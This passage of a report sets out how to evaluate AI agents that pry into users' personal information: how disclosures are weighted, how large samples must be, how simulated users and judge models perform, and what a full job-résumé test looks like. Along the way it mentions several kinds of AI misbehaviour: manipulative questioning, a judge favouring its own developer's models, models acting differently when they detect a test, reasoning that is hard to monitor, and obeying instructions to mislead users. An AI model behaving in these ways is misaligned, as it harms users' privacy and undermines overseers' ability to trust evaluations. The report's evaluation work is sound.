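The total is 0.85 per person. Without weights, the result would be that the tested agent obtained 29 more true facts from every 100 people, only four of them convictions. If the evaluators had given a conviction a weight of 20, convictions would have contributed more to the total than salaries. They should therefore get the weights from independent raters, fix them before the trial, and publish the unweighted differences too. They should also apply the weight to the answer that puts someone at risk, since "No, I've never been convicted" reveals very little.

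The measure counts only true disclosures because people lie to agents they distrust. Suppose a blunt agent gets an average of ten disclosures per person, 40 percent of them false, while a sympathetic agent gets seven, 5 percent of them false. The sympathetic agent gets more true disclosures per person (6.65 compared with 6), but counting every answer would rank the blunt agent higher.

Evaluators should report false answers separately because giving one can still hurt the user. A job seeker who invents an age to get past a question, for example, may get advice that doesn't suit them. Evaluators should also separately report facts that a reader could infer from the conversation. Otherwise, an agent that asks about someone's commute to learn where they live would score zero.

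### How many people it takes

Many of the effects that survey researchers have found are small. The ethics rating, for example, raised *New York Times* readers' admissions of intrusive behaviors from 19 to 24 percent. To detect a rise of that size on one yes-or-no item, with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

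With p₁ = 0.19 and p₂ = 0.24, this is 7.84 × 0.3363 / 0.0025, or about 1,055.

Each of the 12 chatbots in the 502-person trial had 40 to 45 participants. With groups that small, the chance of detecting such a rise is about 9 percent. For a comparison of two chatbots to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, the admission rate would have to rise from 19 to about 46 percent. Zhan and colleagues had planned for medium-sized effects, and they compared the number of facts people disclosed, which provides more information than a single yes-or-no answer. The trial was large enough for that purpose, but it can't rule out effects of the size that wording usually has.

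Asking about several things reduces the number of people needed. If each person answers k questions and the answers correlate at ρ, the variance of a person's average is smaller by a factor of

[1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

With nine questions and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 0.29, so about 305 people per group would be enough. The *New York Times* experiment, which had nine intrusive items, had about 445 people per group. But an average over nine questions doesn't show which facts people disclosed, and evaluators who care about one of those facts still need about 1,055 people per group.

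Missing records push the number up again. If researchers can check the answers of only half the participants, they need twice as many.

### Can simulated users replace people?

A language model can simulate a thousand users in an afternoon, so simulated samples could be much larger than these. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well models predict real people's privacy choices. It used data on 1,000 people from five published studies, including Zufferey and colleagues' survey of chatbot users. Nine models received information about each person's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and sometimes their age, gender or education. The models then predicted how that person had answered questions such as how often they share personal identifiers with a chatbot.

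The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 40.4 percent of the answers right, compared with 36.3 percent when given no information about the person. Larger models and more reasoning hardly helped. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, possibly because the models overestimated how freely they share. Stated concern about privacy alone was often a worse predictor than experience with AI. Evaluators who create a cautious user by writing "you are worried about privacy" may therefore get a simulated user who behaves unlike most worried people.

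The scoring was strict, since on a five-point scale a prediction of "often" for someone who answered "sometimes" counted as wrong. An evaluation also needs only the average difference between two agents, so errors about individuals could cancel out. The more serious problem is that they might not. If simulated users are too easily moved by sympathy, every sympathetic agent will look more effective than it is, and adding more simulated users will make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias. PrivacySim can't show whether this happens, because it uses questionnaire answers rather than live conversations.

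Simulated users are more reliable for measuring what a model asks than for predicting what people would answer, but they can distort even what the model asks. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. A small set of conversations with real people would show the size of this distortion.

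### Judges, and models that notice the test

Thousands of conversations contain too many questions for people to code by hand, so evaluators use a language model as a judge and check a sample of its decisions. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against 5,401 human annotations and used it only for public policy, the subject on which they had tested it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took the majority vote of three judges from different model families than the assistants, and people agreed with the result 93 percent of the time. Using judges from different families seems wise, because one of the judges in DarkBench, a Gemini model, was more lenient than the others when rating whether Gemini models favored their developer's products.

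Some decisions are also harder for judges than others. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, three judge models agreed closely about how much private information a conversation revealed (0.824, where 1 is perfect), but less about whether the reply had served its purpose (0.606). Deciding whether a task needs a certain fact is more like the second, harder decision, and even judges that agree on it can all be wrong.

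As with a monitor, small errors matter most when the conduct is rare. If 1 percent of a model's questions are manipulative, and the judge catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will report a rate of 5.85 percent. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

which gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 1 percent. The correction fails if the judge makes different mistakes with different agents, for example by treating all warmth as manipulation.

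A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic reviewed its training data for cases where the model wrote that it was aware of a grader. Such remarks are useful evidence, but their absence proves little. Mythos 5.1 was among the models best able to control what appears in their written reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

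Evaluators can check whether a model recognizes tests by mixing test conversations with real ones that users have agreed to share, and asking the model to pick out the tests. If it can, its good conduct in the tests may not carry over to real conversations. Evaluators can then remove whatever made the tests recognizable, such as a user who mentions a salary, a diagnosis and a home address in the first message.

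### Testing on people

An experiment on manipulative questioning has to expose people to it, and if the questioning works, the researchers collect those people's private information. Participants also can't know the purpose in advance, or they would be on their guard.

Zhan and colleagues had their university's ethics board approve the trial and ran the models on the university's own computers. Akbulut and colleagues worked under a Google DeepMind ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Their participants watched a video explaining the study and had to pass a quiz on it. They avoided real harm by inventing the funds and food supplements that people chose between. That precaution is right, but it means such experiments can't show how a desperate person with a lot to lose would react.

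Participants' right to withdraw their data also affects the results. People who have just learned that a chatbot was manipulating them may take back their data, and those who confided the most have the most reason to. The remaining data would then make the most effective agent look less effective than it was. Researchers can't keep the withdrawn conversations, but they can report how many people withdrew from each group.

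The best protection for participants is to ask only for facts that the researchers already hold with permission, so that a participant who gives in reveals nothing new to them. The researchers can check each answer against their records, note whether it was true, false or missing, and delete the text. This rules out some of the most sensitive subjects, such as unrecorded crimes.

### One complete evaluation

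Suppose evaluators want to test a model that operators will use to help people find jobs. They work with a university whose recent graduates agreed in an earlier alumni survey to let researchers use their files. The model's task is to improve a résumé. The evaluators choose five facts from the files that the task doesn't require: the graduate's age, and whether they received financial aid, owed fees, failed a course or got an academic warning. A separate group of graduates rates how uncomfortable they would be if a stranger knew each fact, and the evaluators use these ratings as weights.

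**Unasked extraction.** The system prompt contains only an instruction to help with the résumé. A language model plays 200 invented graduates in five conversations each, and in half of the conversations the graduate declines to answer the first personal question. The evaluators count the conversations in which the tested model asks an unnecessary personal question. They also count how often it returns to a refused question, gives a misleading reason for asking, or leaves out a necessary question. They repeat the test with 100 volunteers to check whether the model behaves differently with simulated users than with people.

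**Obedience.** The same invented graduates talk to the model under 20 system prompts, which cover five levels of instruction in four wordings each. The mildest level tells the model to ask openly for one extra fact, and the most extreme tells it to mislead the user about why the operator wants that fact. The evaluators record refusals for each level separately, because obeying the mildest instruction may be reasonable. They also check every turn, because a model may obey at first and then return to ordinary help.

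In both parts, a judge model from another developer codes the questions, and two trained readers code 300 of the conversations without seeing its decisions.

To measure the model's effect on people, evaluators randomly assign job-seeking graduates to the task-only agent, the plain-asking agent, or the tested model under an instruction that it obeyed and that an ethics committee has approved. With 1,055 people in each group, they can detect a rise from 19 to 24 percent in the share who truthfully admit failing a course. If a fifth of participants withdraw or drop out, evaluators need to recruit about 1,320 per group, or nearly 4,000 in all. At $4 per person, the rate paid in the 2025 trial, that costs about $16,000. If the model also pried without being instructed to, a fourth group should talk to it without the instruction.

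For each fact, the evaluators record whether the person disclosed it truthfully, gave a false answer, declined to answer, was never asked, or left. The count includes everyone who started a conversation and did not withdraw their data, so an agent can't improve its score by driving cautious people away. The main result is E for the tested model compared with the plain-asking agent, reported with an uncertainty range.

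The evaluators then publish the scores side by side. A hypothetical model might ask for an unnecessary fact in 3 percent of ordinary conversations, obey 14 of the 20 system prompts, and score 0.25 above plain asking. Averaging these scores would hide the main problem, obedience, which the developer could address by training the model to refuse the worst instructions.

The result would apply to that version of the model and to graduates of that university. Akbulut and colleagues found that participants in India usually responded differently from those in the UK and the US, so a developer that sells the model in all three countries would need to repeat the part of the test that involves people in each country.
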